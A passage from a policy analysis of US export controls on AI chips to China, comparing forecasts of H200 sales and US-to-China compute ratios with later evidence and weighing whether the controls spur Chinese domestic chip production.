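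IFP estimates in its summary that chips made in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted. Its detailed results for unrestricted sales differ slightly. They are 1.3 to 4.0 times, apparently with Blackwell chips at their 8-bit speed, and 2.1 to 6.7 times at their 4-bit speed. These ratios cover only new chips, so even the lowest would have left the United States with a much larger total stock of computing power.

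McGuire considered sales of 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The first 3 million would have given China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. They would have been enough for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to each build a site with 750,000 H200s. McGuire deliberately used a high estimate of Huawei's production, 2 million chips in 2026, which makes the H200s look less important and so weakens the case McGuire was arguing.

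Grunewald, who has called for stronger action against smuggling, forecast China's purchases through each channel. The forecast total was about 810,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 380,000 to 1.5 million.

| Channel | Grunewald's forecast for 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 60%, or 490,000 H100e | 89,000–122,000 sold by late October |
| Ascends made in China | 25%, or 200,000 | 880,000 H100e of Ascends, using parts from all sources, by Epoch's forecast |
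| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries | 15%, or 120,000 | no estimate for 2026 |

The total may fall within Grunewald's interval, but the mix is very different. Nvidia sold at most a quarter of the H200s that Grunewald expected and at most 4% of those in McGuire's scenario. The January 2026 rule had already made McGuire's number impossible by capping sales at about 900,000.

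The next table shows how much the number of H200s matters. It assumes the United States gains 17.4 million H100e in 2026, the Institute for Progress's figure for American production. For China, it adds about 160,000 H100e from other Chinese makers to Epoch's forecast for Huawei. It leaves out smuggling and any chips that American buyers would lose to China.

| H200s sold to China in 2026 | China's gain | American gain ÷ Chinese gain |
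|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million H100e | 17 |
| 122,000, the most Nvidia had sold by late October | 1.2 million | 15 |
| 900,000, the US cap | 1.9 million | 9 |
| 3 million, McGuire's scenario | 4.0 million | 4 |

Actual sales barely changed the ratio of US to Chinese computing power. The forecasts were wrong mainly about how Beijing would respond. IFP expected Chinese companies to buy significant volumes of the H200 because China had no comparable chip and, as of December 2025, hadn't restricted it. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but Beijing also restricted the better H200 after Washington approved it. In August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described H200 shipments as highly uncertain.

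### The dispute over domestic production

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls only push Chinese rivals to innovate (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*). Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but sales figures appear to support him. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker, rose about 44-fold as Nvidia's H20 sales to China stopped. Chinese companies took nearly 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Dominance in China Erodes* (2026). TrendForce expects domestic chips to take almost 90% of the high-end market in 2026. Developers are also adapting more models to Chinese hardware, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

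Market share is weak evidence of faster production, because Chinese makers gain share when Nvidia leaves the market, even if they make no more chips. Cambricon's growth also started from a very low base. By ChinaTalk's count, all the chips Cambricon has made equal 44,000 H100e, less than the H20s Nvidia sold in one quarter.

Huawei's production is better evidence for Huang's argument. In 2024 and 2025 the company relied heavily on TSMC dies and foreign memory. Epoch AI expects it to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, about 500,000 of them from chips that probably use Chinese memory. The controls on foreign memory gave Huawei a strong reason to design the 950PR around a type of memory that Chinese factories could already supply.

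The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese companies can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's total instead of replacing domestic ones. It also expects Beijing to favour Chinese chips whatever Washington does. Evidence from 2026 supports both points. Huawei couldn't keep up with its orders, and Beijing limited H200 purchases even when the United States allowed them.

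Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. Limits on Nvidia's exports send customers to Huawei, but limits on memory and chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to supply them. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, and Epoch expects that gap to last through 2030.

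Extra demand can't raise Huawei's output much while memory is scarce, but the revenue can pay for new factories. Tom's Hardware reported that Morgan Stanley expected Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, which is more than Chinese companies spent on all their H20s. If this money speeds up production, most of the effect will appear in later years, so the current estimates can't rule out such an effect.

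Chinese developers' accounts support the view that the controls limit China's computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. *A big lesson of my China visit*, an Understanding AI article based on visits to Moonshot and other companies, concluded that shortages were holding Chinese AI back. Shortages alone don't prove that the controls are responsible, since Nvidia can barely meet American demand either. But unlike American companies, Chinese companies can't order Nvidia's best chips.

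Controls can reduce China's computing power now and still increase its domestic production later. Epoch projects that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM. Even if the controls caused all of that production, Huawei would need more than two years at that rate to replace the 2.2 million H100e that China missed out on in 2024 and 2025 under the 19% assumption. Under the 10% assumption, it would need about one year. Chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, would shorten both times.
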